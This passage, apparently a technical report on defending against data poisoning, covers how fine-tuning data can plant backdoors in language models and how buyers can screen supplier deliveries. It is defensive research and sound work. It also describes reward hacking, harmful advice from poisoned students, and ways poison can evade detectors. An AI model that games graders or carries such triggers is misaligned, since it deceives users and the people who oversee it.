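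The grading experiment concerns reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the letter of a scoring rule but ignores the task. One poisoned example asks for a definition scored by its share of technical terms, and the answer is only a list of such terms. The poisoned examples had a system prompt instructing the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. Developers sometimes add such a prompt in the hope that the model will connect the bad behaviour with the instruction and behave well without it. The clean examples had the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." and used the original model's answers to other tasks from the same collection.

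Each training set contained 970 examples. When the student was trained on poison alone, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were harmful with the grading prompt present, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When 194 of the examples (20%) were poisoned and the rest were clean, the figure was 15.7%. One such answer advised waiting after a four-year-old might have swallowed a button battery. Under the ordinary assistant prompt, the rate stayed at 4.5%. Clarke and colleagues reported each run at its worst point in training, which inflates the numbers slightly. Students trained only on clean examples reached 5.4% by the same measure, so the 6.7% for poison alone is barely above the baseline, while the 15.7% is well above it.

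### Why clean data can strengthen the poison

Every poisoned list contains two features, the task (continue some numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael), so the data cannot show which of them goes with German. Clarke and colleagues model how the student links these features to German with ridge regression, which fits the data while keeping its coefficients small.

Let b_task and b_trig be the shares of the trait that the student credits to the task and to the trigger. A poisoned example shows the whole trait, so the two shares should add up to 1. A clean example has the task without the trait, so b_task should be 0. Leaving out random noise, the student minimises

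n_p(1 − b_task − b_trig)² + (a + q·n_c)·b_task² + c·b_trig²,

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for the same task. The constants a and c are the costs of crediting the task and the trigger. The task fills the whole prompt, so a tiny change in the weights is enough to connect it with German, and a is small. The trigger is one name, which requires a larger change, so c is large. At the minimum,

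(a + q·n_c)·b_task = c·b_trig, and b_trig = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500 and no clean data, the task gets 1,500/50 = 30 times as much credit as the trigger. An ordinary question that mentions Michael contains the trigger but not the number task, so the student shows only about 3% of the trait and answers in English. Adding 1,450 matching clean examples raises the penalty for crediting the task from 50 to 1,500, the same as the penalty for crediting the trigger, so the two get equal credit.

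| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Credit to the task | Credit to the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | None | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 1,450, same task | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 5,000 | 100,000, same task | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 5,000 | 100,000, unrelated | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 100,000, same task | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Further experiments by Clarke and colleagues match the last two rows. When they replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, while 500 produced German answers in up to 21% of cases and 1,500 in up to 78%. Removing the name from every example also reduced the rate to zero in all nine versions they tried.

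Measurements of the model's hidden states also support the explanation. Clarke and colleagues measured how far training had shifted the hidden states for ordinary questions in the direction that an instruction to answer in German shifts them. In a student trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone, the shift was 100 units for Michael and 51 for other names, too small to change its answers. In the student trained on the mixture, the shift was 600 units for Michael, while the hidden states for other names moved almost at right angles to that direction.

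The regression is only a rough model. It puts the peak at 30% poison only if q is about 0.18, which seems low for clean prompts that differ from the poisoned ones mainly in the name. It also predicts that training on poisoned examples alone never teaches the backdoor, but Gemma-3-4b-it learned it from 50,000 poisoned lists and no clean data. The regression also leaves out batches, the small groups of examples used in each training step. With 500 poisoned lists, the effect faded once a batch contained fewer than one of them on average.

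Clarke and colleagues tested two small open-weight models and a digit classifier, and most of the language-model runs used LoRA. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes this kind of transmission to LoRA. When Clarke and colleagues instead trained all the weights of Gemma-3-4b-it, all nine students learned to answer Michael in German, but six later lost the behaviour completely.

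### A delivery that passes on its own

A delivery can pass every test in isolation and still do harm in the final mixture. Suppose a supplier delivers 5,000 coding pairs that all mention the quarterly build, and the model that wrote the answers had an unwanted trait. The buyer fine-tunes a test model on the delivery alone, tries it with and without the phrase, and finds nothing. Activation clustering and CUBE cannot help, since they need a model that has learned the backdoor and this one has not. The buyer then adds 25,000 of its own coding pairs, none of which contain the phrase. The training data now has examples both with and without the phrase, so the finished assistant may learn to show the trait whenever a user mentions the quarterly build.

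The original delivery of 30,000 pairs is less likely to mislead a buyer in this way because its clean pairs already provide the contrast. The danger is greatest when every pair in a delivery contains the trigger. That can happen by accident, for example if all of one supplier's pairs follow a template that the buyer's own data lacks.

Training the test model on the full mixture would at least expose it to the same contrast as the final model. The large shift in hidden states for Michael suggests that such a backdoor might then be visible in activations. But the researchers measured that shift on chat questions, not on the training examples a buyer has to sort, and did not run any of the detectors.

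### What evasion costs the attacker

An outside supplier usually cannot see the buyer's model, training settings or other data, and the attacks in this section depend on all of these. Subliminal learning in its original form needs a teacher built on the buyer's base model, and training a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o had almost no effect. Phantom transfer works across models, but unpredictably. After training on Reagan datasets from the same teacher, Llama-3.1-8B named Reagan 74% of the time and Gemma-4-12B only 6%. Of the 30 public figures Draganov and colleagues tried on Gemma-3-27B, only 11 gained ten percentage points or more. Homeopathic learning needs clean data that resembles the poison, enough poisoned examples in each batch and a suitable optimiser. With plain gradient descent instead of the usual adaptive optimiser, the model never learned to answer in German from the number lists.

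These difficulties reduce the risk but don't remove it. A supplier learns the task from the buyer's order and can test the attack on the few open models that most companies use. It can also include the contrasting clean examples in its delivery, although the buyer could then find the backdoor by testing that data alone. An attacker with many customers doesn't need every attempt to succeed.

Making poisoned examples that look clean would also be much easier for someone inside the company. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* raises the possibility that an attacker with access to a model during training could use it to produce harmless-looking poisoned examples tailored to that model.

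## False alarms when poisoned examples are rare

Most suppliers have no reason to plant anything, so a buyer who screens every delivery will mostly screen clean ones. Detection papers seldom test filters on entirely clean data. Zhao and colleagues did so in an appendix to *GradSentry*, running three filters on four question-answering datasets that contained no poison. The table gives the share of the data that each filter kept, and an ideal filter would have kept everything.

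| Dataset | CUBE | GraCeFul | GradSentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 79.5% | 52.5% | 89.4% |
| FreebaseQA | 66.2% | 95.7% | 99.9% |
| CoQA | 56.8% | 77.6% | 99.9% |
| NQ | 91.2% | 91.7% | 99.4% |
| Average | 73.4% | 79.4% | 97.2% |

CUBE did worst on CoQA, where it discarded 43% of the clean examples. GraCeFul and GradSentry both did worst on WebQA, where GraCeFul discarded 48% and GradSentry discarded 11%.

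GraCeFul's losses on unpoisoned data are surprising, because it flagged no clean examples when a tenth of the same datasets was poisoned. It always splits the data into two groups and discards the smaller one. When a tenth of the responses end with the same planted sentence, the smaller group is the poison. Without poison, GraCeFul separates two kinds of clean example and can discard anything from a single example to half the delivery. This can look like a real detection, as on FreebaseQA, where it discarded 4.3% of the clean examples, a believable poison rate.

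CUBE keeps a whole delivery only if all the examples fall into one cluster. On WebQA and FreebaseQA, it discarded about as much clean data with poison present as without, because the clean data itself was varied. GradSentry scores each example separately and doesn't have to discard any group, so it could keep nearly all the examples in three of the datasets.

### The base rate

Suppose a delivery of 100,000 examples contains 250 poisoned ones, and that each filter catches all 250 and flags clean examples at its average rate from the clean-only test.

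| Filter | Clean examples flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| CUBE | About 26,600 | 0.9% |
| GraCeFul | About 20,600 | 1.2% |
| GradSentry | About 2,800 | 8% |

This is only an illustration. The four datasets each have between 3,400 and 5,000 short factual questions, and a contractor's data could give quite different false-alarm rates. GradSentry's rate varied more than a hundredfold between datasets. It would flag 60 clean examples at its FreebaseQA rate, with 81% precision, and 10,600 at its WebQA rate, with 2% precision.

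If π is the poison rate, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

For at least half of the flagged examples to be poisoned, the false alarm rate f must be no higher than πd/(1 − π), which is 0.25% in this delivery even with perfect detection. Larger deliveries require a lower rate. If the near-constant poison counts that Souly and colleagues found hold for a delivery of a million examples, 250 poisoned examples could still be enough for an attack to work, and the limit on f would be 0.025%.

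Computer security has long faced this problem. *The base-rate fallacy and the difficulty of intrusion detection* (Stefan Axelsson, 2000) argued that software for detecting network attacks needs a very low false alarm rate because attacks are so rare. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), the data-mining methods popular at the time failed because none achieved a false alarm rate below one in a thousand, and researchers still don't have a clear idea of how low the rate needs to be.

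Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect in financial data, where official records show which detections are real. Their detector looked for sudden moves in US stock futures at the times of economic announcements. On the dates of Federal Reserve meetings, every detection was genuine, because every date had an announcement. On the first Fridays of each month, when employment figures usually come out, 91% of detections were genuine. They then ran the detector on business days 6 to 16 of each month, about a tenth of which had an inflation release. Precision fell to 18.3%, close to the 17.7% predicted by the formula and far below the 95.5% expected from averaging the first two results. The detector accepted 36% of the dates without an announcement, a fault that the Federal Reserve test could not reveal because it included no such dates.

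Detection and false alarm rates carry over to new data only if the cut-off stays fixed and the new data resembles the old. Huang and colleagues conclude that both rates carry over and precision does not, which is too strong for some detectors. By their own counts, the detection rate ranged from 66% to 90% across the three sets of dates. GraCeFul's false alarm rate on WebQA rose from zero to 48% when the data contained no poisoned examples.

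### Recovering a false alarm rate from an F1 score

Many papers report a filter's F1 score and detection rate but not its false alarm rate. A reader who knows the poison rate can work it out. The F1 score is twice the number of poisoned examples caught, divided by the number flagged plus the number poisoned. As shares of the dataset, this is

F1 = 2πd / (πd + (1 − π)f + π),

which gives

f = π(2d/F1 − d − 1) / (1 − π).

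When 10% of the data is poisoned and the filter catches every poisoned example, the false alarm rate is (2/F1 − 2)/9. This formula gives CUBE's false alarm rates on question answering. For example, an F1 score of 39% means the filter flagged about 35% of the clean data.

High F1 scores also need to be recalculated for data with less poison. GradSentry's score of 97.6% on NQ, also measured with 10% poison, corresponds to a false alarm rate of about 0.6%. If only 0.25% of the data were poisoned, its F1 score would fall to 47% at the same false alarm rate, even if it caught every poisoned example.

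GradSentry's average F1 score falls to 82% at poison rates up to 5%, mostly because of the same effect. It separates poisoned from clean examples about equally well across poison rates, but when poison is rare, clean examples make up more of what it flags. If it caught every poisoned example and flagged clean ones at the same rate as in data with no poison, its F1 score would average 86% at 5% poison and 72% at 1%.

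### Legitimate behaviour that resembles a backdoor

The question-answering datasets are far more uniform than most contractors' data. A contractor's dataset for a general assistant teaches many behaviours that depend on features of the prompt, such as replying in Spanish when asked, obeying a system prompt that demands a certain format, and refusing to discuss certain topics. These behaviours are intended, but Hughes and colleagues point out that a prompt beginning "Respond Spanish:" works inside the model much as a trigger does.

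Other groups form by accident. A supplier may use a template for one type of request, or a worker may open every answer with the same phrase. Suppose the delivery of 100,000 examples includes 800 in Portuguese, 600 with a system prompt that requires a table, 500 refusals and 400 from a worker who comments every line of code. All four groups are larger than the 250 poisoned examples and may be just as uniform. By the variance formula ε(1 − ε)Δ², the Portuguese examples add about three times as much variance as the poison if both groups are equally far from the rest. A search for the strongest direction or for small, dense clusters could easily find these groups before the poison.

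Image datasets have the same problem. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* describes models trained on the ImageNet photo dataset that classify many different pictures as "tennis ball" when a tennis ball is added, even though nobody had tampered with the training data. The researchers also created a deliberate backdoor by pasting hats onto pictures of cats and leaving the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the model more likely to classify them as "cat". They ask whether a detector should flag such training images at all, since cats in hats are plausible and correctly labelled.

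A planted condition can still differ from a legitimate one inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters to continue English text in French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. Features from sparse autoencoders distinguished prompts containing this trigger from ordinary translation requests with a near-perfect F1 score. But the researchers chose those features knowing which prompts contained the trigger, information a buyer would not have.

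Planted refusals may be harder to tell apart from wanted ones. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports that backdoors that make a model refuse harmless requests were harder to suppress than others. The paper says this is likely because they reuse the model's legitimate safety mechanisms. If so, a detector that reacts to those mechanisms would also react to the refusals the buyer ordered.

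False alarms can also come from clean examples that resemble a real trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B using various phrases for Joe Biden. The names Donald Trump and Barack Obama, which they had not used as triggers, also activated it up to 97% of the time. A screen based on the model's reaction to the trigger could therefore flag clean examples about other presidents along with the poisoned ones.

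### Whether the buyer must know the attacker's aim

In their post about the benchmark, Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants it to do. They say a model has an almost unlimited number of harmless behaviours that resemble backdoors, so a search for any conditional behaviour will produce many false positives. They add that a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears, so a defender who doesn't know what to look for will find nothing.

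The second reason is weaker for a buyer. Hughes and colleagues consider a defender who lacks the training data, perhaps because the attacker deleted the poisoned examples. A buyer can run every delivered prompt through the fine-tuned model, including any that contain the trigger.

Several methods also find backdoors when the attacker's aim is unknown. The scanner from *The Trigger in the Haystack* searches text the model has memorised, and it works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models with a backdoor for insecure code. That is encouraging for the coding assistant, whose flaws also vary from one example to the next. The same paper warns that the scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

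The matched reference model of Haselhorst and colleagues also requires no description of the attack, but a person must decide what in its ranking counts as malicious. When the researchers examined Qwen2.5-7B, prompts on politically sensitive subjects in China scored 5 standard deviations above a benign group. They could link this to the model's later training, but could not show that anyone had installed it on purpose. They expect any two separately trained models to disagree somewhat on sensitive prompts, because the models refuse different things, and they have no formal way to distinguish this disagreement from tampering.

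These results support a narrower version of the argument. A method can find unusual behaviour without information about the attacker's aim, but somebody then needs a standard to judge whether that behaviour is acceptable. The order a buyer placed with its supplier already provides one.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested this idea in a scenario where a team receives a fine-tuned model from a contractor. A script compares the model's weights with those of the base model and lists the tokens that fine-tuning affected most. A language model reads this one-page list, six example tasks and a brief describing the intended changes, then judges whether the fine-tuned model does anything else that matters for security. The main backdoor made a small code model, Gemma 3 270M, send web requests to the wrong host when a trigger phrase was present.

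The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the brief said that the change of host was intended, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47, although the weights had not changed. Whether the behaviour counted as an attack therefore depended only on the brief.

The test still depends partly on knowing the attack's aim. Bulut designed the page while working with the redirect backdoor, and the method did worse on other attacks. It caught 11 of 16 models that used a look-alike domain, 6 of 15 that sent an extra request and none of 12 that changed one character of the host name. It also missed all 48 backdoored models trained with LoRA.

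Base rates also matter when screening whole deliveries. If one model in 100 had the main backdoor, the reviewer's detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 28%, so nearly three in four alarms would concern an honest supplier.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* replaces knowledge of the aim with an assumption about the trigger, namely that it is the strongest feature in the dataset. The strength of a feature is the change in the model's output, on examples that have the feature, when one more such example joins the training set. If g(k) is the average output after training on k examples with the feature, its strength is

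s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

The reasoning is that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no basis for choosing the planted one. But a clean delivery also has a strongest feature, so this reasoning does not help there. An ordinary request for Spanish might score low, because the base model can already respond to it. A company rule that every answer about refunds must end with a case number could score high, because the model has to learn it from the delivery.

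### Choosing a threshold

A detector that scores each example needs a cut-off, and a cut-off that suits one model or dataset can be wrong for another. With Llama-2-7B, GradSentry's best cut-offs were 0.81 to 0.82 on WebQA, compared with about 0.75 on the other three datasets. On FreebaseQA, Zhao and colleagues found that the best cut-offs were around 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral, and often around 0.80 for Vicuna and Pythia. They could identify these cut-offs only because they knew which examples were poisoned.

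GradSentry's automatic threshold depends on finding two peaks in the scores. With 250 poisoned examples among 100,000, the second peak may be too small to stand out unless very few clean examples score that high. If it doesn't stand out, the method uses a default threshold of 0.7, which is lower than the best value for most of the models and so flags more clean examples. The method could also mistake two groups of clean examples, such as short and long answers, for the two peaks.

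Scores for whole models have the same weakness. CANARY's alarm depends on the standard deviation of clean models' scores, which Parekh found to be 0.59 for one small model and 578 for another. The buyer therefore needs clean fine-tunes of its own base model to set the alarm.

Training settings can also cause false alarms. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) sets its threshold at the highest score among held-out clean models. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 5% and 6% above it. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms, and the method still caught every backdoored model in that run. For Qwen, however, the threshold is based on a single clean model, so another clean model from the same distribution has an even chance of exceeding it.

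A detector that raises no false alarms in a test may still have a false-alarm rate above zero. If it flags none of n clean cases, its true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. A dataset of 5,000 with 10% poison has 4,500 clean examples, so a test on it with no false alarms is compatible with a rate as high as 0.07%, or about 67 false alarms in the delivery of 100,000. When Bulut repeated the test on a larger model, the reviewer flagged none of 27 clean models, which is compatible with a rate as high as 11%.

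### What an AUROC hides

AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks poisoned examples above clean ones. It does not depend on a threshold or the poison rate, so a buyer cannot tell from it how many false alarms to expect.

Two detectors with an AUROC of 0.99 can produce very different numbers of false alarms on the delivery with 250 poisoned examples. Suppose the first scores 99% of the poisoned examples above every clean example and the rest below every clean example. With the right threshold, it catches about 247 poisoned examples with no false alarms. The second scores 1% of the clean examples above every poisoned one and ranks everything else correctly. The buyer must review about 1,000 clean examples before reaching the first poisoned one, and precision never exceeds 20% at any threshold. The 800 examples in Portuguese and a few odd templates would be enough to produce the second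 pattern.

Real scores usually overlap more smoothly. If poisoned and clean examples both had bell-shaped scores with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.99 would put their averages 3.3 standard deviations apart. A threshold that caught 80% of the poisoned examples would also flag 0.7% of the clean ones, for a total of about 900 flagged examples, 200 of them poisoned. Raising the detection rate to 95% would flag another 38 poisoned examples and more than 4,000 additional clean ones.

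## Screening a supplier's delivery in practice

A buyer cannot read thousands of flagged examples with equal care and needs a way to decide which to read first. Combining several checks with records of who wrote each example helps set that order. The table lists the steps in sequence. The evidence for these steps comes from separate experiments, so it does not show how well they work together.

| Step | Evidence |
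|---|---|
| 1. Record the supplier, batch and worker for every example | Reasoned advice |
| 2. Score every example with the base model | Tests on short question answering |
| 3. Fine-tune a disposable copy and compare it with the base model | Tests of whether a model has a backdoor, but few of which examples planted it |
| 4. Review flagged examples in groups | A demonstration on film reviews |
| 5. Remove or correct the poisoned examples | Removal: tests on classifiers and language models. Correction: mainly a test on handwritten digits |
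| 6. Retrain and test again | Tests with triggers that the researchers knew |
| 7. Repeat the check on the final mixture of data | Reasoned from the experiments on homeopathic learning |

### Who wrote each example

If the buyer knows who wrote each pair, it can count the flagged pairs by worker. Suppose 60 workers each wrote 500 of the coding assistant's 30,000 pairs, and one of them wrote all 300 poisoned ones. A screen with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 2% would flag about 244 of that worker's pairs and about 10 of each other worker's. About 98% of that worker's flagged pairs would be poisoned, compared with 29% of the flagged pairs in the whole delivery. Even if the worker had poisoned only 30 pairs, the screen would flag about 33 of their 500, while an honest worker's count would rarely exceed 20 by chance.

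Real counts vary more than this because workers have habits. An honest worker who comments every line of code may collect many flags, so a high count does not prove tampering, but the buyer can use it to decide whose examples to read first. The records don't help if a malicious supplier spreads the poisoned examples evenly across its workers or invents their names. Inventing names is harder if workers submit their examples through the buyer's system.

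A buyer who knows the data's provenance still needs a way to examine the examples. Chen and colleagues discuss earlier defences, including one based on provenance, that judged training data by its effect on a classifier's performance. That approach fails against a backdoor because the buyer has no test data that contains the trigger.

A buyer can also write the prompts, which forces an attacker to choose a trigger from the phrases and topics already in them. Withholding the base model's name and the training settings makes it harder for the attacker to test poisoned examples in advance.

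### Scoring before training

The easiest checks use only the text. For coding pairs, a security scanner for source code can help even if it misses most of the flaws. Suppose it finds 30% of the planted flaws and reports a flaw in 2% of clean responses. It would then report flaws in about 90 of the 300 pairs that mention the quarterly build, compared with about 6 if those responses were clean. The buyer can calculate the rate of reported flaws for every common phrase in the prompts without knowing the trigger. The check fails if the scanner misses all the planted flaws, and the Trojan Puzzle attack did evade static detection.

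The buyer can then compute gradient scores with the base model. It should screen the whole delivery at once, because clustering needs enough examples to form groups. It can then count how many flagged examples came from each worker. When Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry on smaller and smaller samples of FreebaseQA, the clustering methods CUBE and GraCeFul could not run on the smallest sample. If the buyer already fears a particular behaviour, persona vectors can provide a second score.

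### The disposable copy

Next, the buyer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the delivery, using the settings planned for the final model, because a lower learning rate might keep the copy from learning a backdoor that the final model would learn. If the model can run commands, the copy needs to run on an isolated machine that stores no passwords and has no network access, since Minnich and colleagues warn that poisoned data can lead to remote code execution.

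The comparison also needs a trustworthy base model. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), an attacker could turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, although frontier AI agents can identify such edits. The buyer can use a checksum published by the original developer to confirm that nobody has altered the file since its release, but this cannot rule out a backdoor already present at release.

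Microsoft's trigger scanner searches text that a model has memorised for possible triggers. The buyer can run it on both the base model and the copy. It needs no extra training or gradients, and Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Candidate triggers that appear only in the copy's results probably come from the delivery. To check one, the buyer can add it to a few dozen ordinary prompts and see whether it changes the copy's answers but not the base model's.

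Microsoft also found that incomplete or garbled versions of a trigger often activate a backdoor, and that in some models a single token from the trigger is enough. So a buyer doesn't need to recover the exact phrase, but should search the delivery for fragments of each candidate trigger. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output. Microsoft says triggers that produce insecure code are harder for it, so a clean result would be weaker evidence that the coding assistant has no backdoor.

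### Reviewing groups and repairing the data

At three minutes per pair, reading all 834 pairs that the screen flagged in the original coding example would take about 42 hours, while reading ten pairs from each of 20 groups would take 10 hours. The pairs in a group might share a worker, a phrase or a cluster, and reading them together can reveal a link between trigger and flaw that isn't visible in a single pair.

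Summarising each cluster speeds up screening. When Chen and colleagues used a topic model to summarise clusters of film reviews, they set it to ignore the words most typical of the whole dataset, so that each summary showed what set its cluster apart. For coding pairs, this would remove common words such as "function" and "return" and might leave a more distinctive one such as "quarterly".

A buyer could use a version of the retraining test to check a suspicious group of text examples. The buyer fine-tunes another copy of the model on the data without that group, has it answer the group's prompts, and compares its answers with the supplier's. If the copy writes safe queries where the supplier wrote unsafe ones, the group probably taught the flaw. As with classifiers, the test can fail if enough poisoned examples remain in the rest of the data.

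Correcting poisoned examples may work better than deleting them. Chen and colleagues gave the poisoned digits their true labels. The equivalent for text is to write a new, safe response and leave the prompt unchanged, including the suspected trigger. Suppose the buyer finds 240 of the 300 poisoned pairs and misses 60. If it corrects the 240, 80% of the prompts that mention the quarterly build will have safe responses, whereas if it deletes them, the only prompts left that mention the build will be the 60 with unsafe responses.

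There is less evidence for correction in language models, although Souly and colleagues greatly weakened their German backdoor with about 100 examples aimed at that behaviour. The buyer also has to correctly judge which response is sound, so someone other than the original supplier should write the replacements.

The buyer should then retrain from the base model, because the disposable copy was trained on the poisoned examples. Tests of the retrained model should include each suspected trigger, fragments of it, and the prompts from the flagged groups. If a trigger still changes the answers, the buyer has missed some of the poisoned examples.

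### The final mixture

A delivery that passes these checks can still do harm when combined with other data, because of homeopathic learning, in which clean data activates poison that had no effect alone. Repeating the GradSentry scores would not reveal this, because each score depends only on the example and the base model. Adding data can move the automatic threshold but not the scores. The buyer has to test a model trained on the full mixture. The final training run can provide that model without an extra run, as long as the buyer keeps it out of use until the tests are complete.

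The tests should focus on features that one supplier's examples share and the rest of the data lacks, such as a name (Michael, in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues), a system prompt or a template heading. A buyer can find these features by counting phrases in each source separately, then add them to ordinary requests on unrelated subjects. Every later delivery changes the mixture, so each one needs a new test.

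### Access to the model

A buyer needs the model's weights to compute activations and gradients. Developers have the weights of their own models, and anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Customers of a closed fine-tuning service cannot get the weights, so they cannot use Microsoft's scanner either, because it needs the model files. They can still check the training text and compare the fine-tuned model's answers with the original model's.

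The customer could also score the delivery with an open model as a stand-in for the closed one. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples had higher entropy in all seven models they tried, so a conspicuous planted sentence would probably stand out in many models. Subtler poison is harder to detect this way, because a response to which the open model assigns high probability could still train a backdoor into the closed model. The company that runs the service could offer to screen the data with the closed model itself.

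### Running times

Wu and colleagues timed the screens on 5,000 CoQA examples, a tenth of them poisoned with an added sentence. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B without a screen took 252 minutes. Screening added 114 minutes with CUBE and 40 with GraCeFul. The final training after CUBE took only 120 minutes, because CUBE had discarded about half the data.

Much of CUBE's screening time is training that a buyer would do anyway. CUBE fine-tunes the model for one pass through the data before clustering, which takes about 84 minutes, since the 252 minutes covered three passes. If the buyer already has a disposable copy, CUBE should add only about 30 minutes.

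Zhao and colleagues ran the same kind of test on much faster hardware. The table compares the times for the 5,000 CoQA examples. The last column scales the range of times across all four of their datasets up to 100,000 examples, assuming time is proportional to the number of examples.

| Screen | RTX 3090 and 4090 cards | H800 cards | 100,000 examples on H800 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | 114 minutes | 12 minutes | 2–5.4 hours |
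| GraCeFul | 40 minutes | 10 minutes | 1.5–3.2 hours |
| GradSentry | No figure | 3 minutes | 48–70 minutes |

The estimate for GradSentry is the most reliable, because GradSentry spends 20–50 milliseconds on each example and does not compare examples. The other two estimates are probably too low. GraCeFul may have to compare every pair of examples, and 100,000 examples form 400 times as many pairs as 5,000 do. Zhao and colleagues leave the training pass out of their analysis of how much computation CUBE needs, so their measured times may leave it out too.

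Memory is another obstacle for GraCeFul. Even after it discards 63/64 of each gradient, about 2 million numbers per example remain. At two bytes per number, they take up about 20 gigabytes for 5,000 examples and 410 gigabytes for 100,000, unless the buyer processes the examples in parts. GradSentry keeps only one score per example.

Training the disposable copy is likely to take longer than computing the gradient scores. On the hardware that Wu and colleagues used, one pass through 100,000 examples of this length would take about 28 hours.

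Longer examples should not slow GradSentry down much. The CoQA inputs are more than five times as long as the FreebaseQA ones but took only about a fifth longer to score, so most of the time seems to be spent handling the gradient rather than processing the text. The effect of a larger model is less certain. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, scoring 100,000 examples on a 70-billion-parameter model would take between 8 and 12 hours. The weights alone would fill about 140 gigabytes, so the buyer would have to split the model across at least two of the 80-gigabyte H800 cards.

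It is unknown whether the gradient methods would still detect poison at that size. Wu and colleagues tested GraCeFul on models with 7 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry on models with 6 to 9 billion.

### Measuring the detection rate

Published detection rates may not apply to a buyer's data, but the buyer can measure its own rate by planting a known trigger in a separate copy of the delivery. It adds a few hundred examples that link the trigger to a harmless behaviour. For the coding assistant, requests that mention a harbour could get answers with variables named after rivers. The people who run the screen should not know which examples are planted. The buyer must keep the test copy and any model trained on it sealed off from production, and should delete both afterwards.

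The planted examples need to resemble the attack the buyer fears. The triggers Wu and colleagues used are easy to reproduce, but a buyer who also copied their planted invitation to click a link would probably overestimate how well the screen detects varied flaws. Planted river names would at least differ from one answer to the next.

The buyer should also fine-tune a model on the test copy and try the trigger to confirm that the test backdoor works. If the model never learned the behaviour, the buyer can learn little about the screen from a low detection rate.

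Testing several triggers gives more information than adding more examples of one, because the examples in a single attack tend to be caught or missed together. They form one cluster or share one direction. If a screen catches 80 of 100 independent examples, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 71% to 87%. If it catches 8 of 10 attacks, the interval for the share of such attacks it can catch is 49% to 94%.

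To measure false alarms, the buyer should also run the screen on the delivery without the planted examples. Testing only with planted examples could miss losses like GraCeFul's on unpoisoned data. The share of the original delivery that the screen flags is a rough upper estimate of the false alarm rate, since a few flagged examples might be real poison.

The buyer can get a baseline by sending the same 2,000 prompts to two suppliers, fine-tuning one copy of the model on each set of answers and running the same checks on both. If the screen flags 9% of one supplier's answers and 1% of the other's, the prompts cannot explain the difference, though house style might. The buyer can also use the second model to calibrate CANARY, which needs models fine-tuned on clean data. The comparison is less useful if both suppliers generate their answers with the same AI model, because both sets could then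 have the same contamination.

### Software and wider precautions

Chen and colleagues released activation clustering in 2018 as part of IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library. Code for GraCeFul and GradSentry is also public. Wu and colleagues extended OpenBackdoor, an open-source framework from Cui and colleagues, to create their attacks and run the rival defences. A buyer could also use OpenBackdoor to make planted tests. Before relying on any of these tools, a buyer should reproduce a published result with it, such as GradSentry's F1 score of 99.8% on FreebaseQA. A much lower score would suggest an installation error or an incompatible version.

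Microsoft advises users to treat its scanner as one part of a broader defence. It also lists measures such as securing the process of building and deploying models, having testers attack them before release, and monitoring their behaviour in production. Monitoring may reveal a backdoor that the screen missed. If a user reports an insecure query, the buyer can search the stored delivery for the examples that led the model to write it, then use the records to find everything else the same worker wrote.
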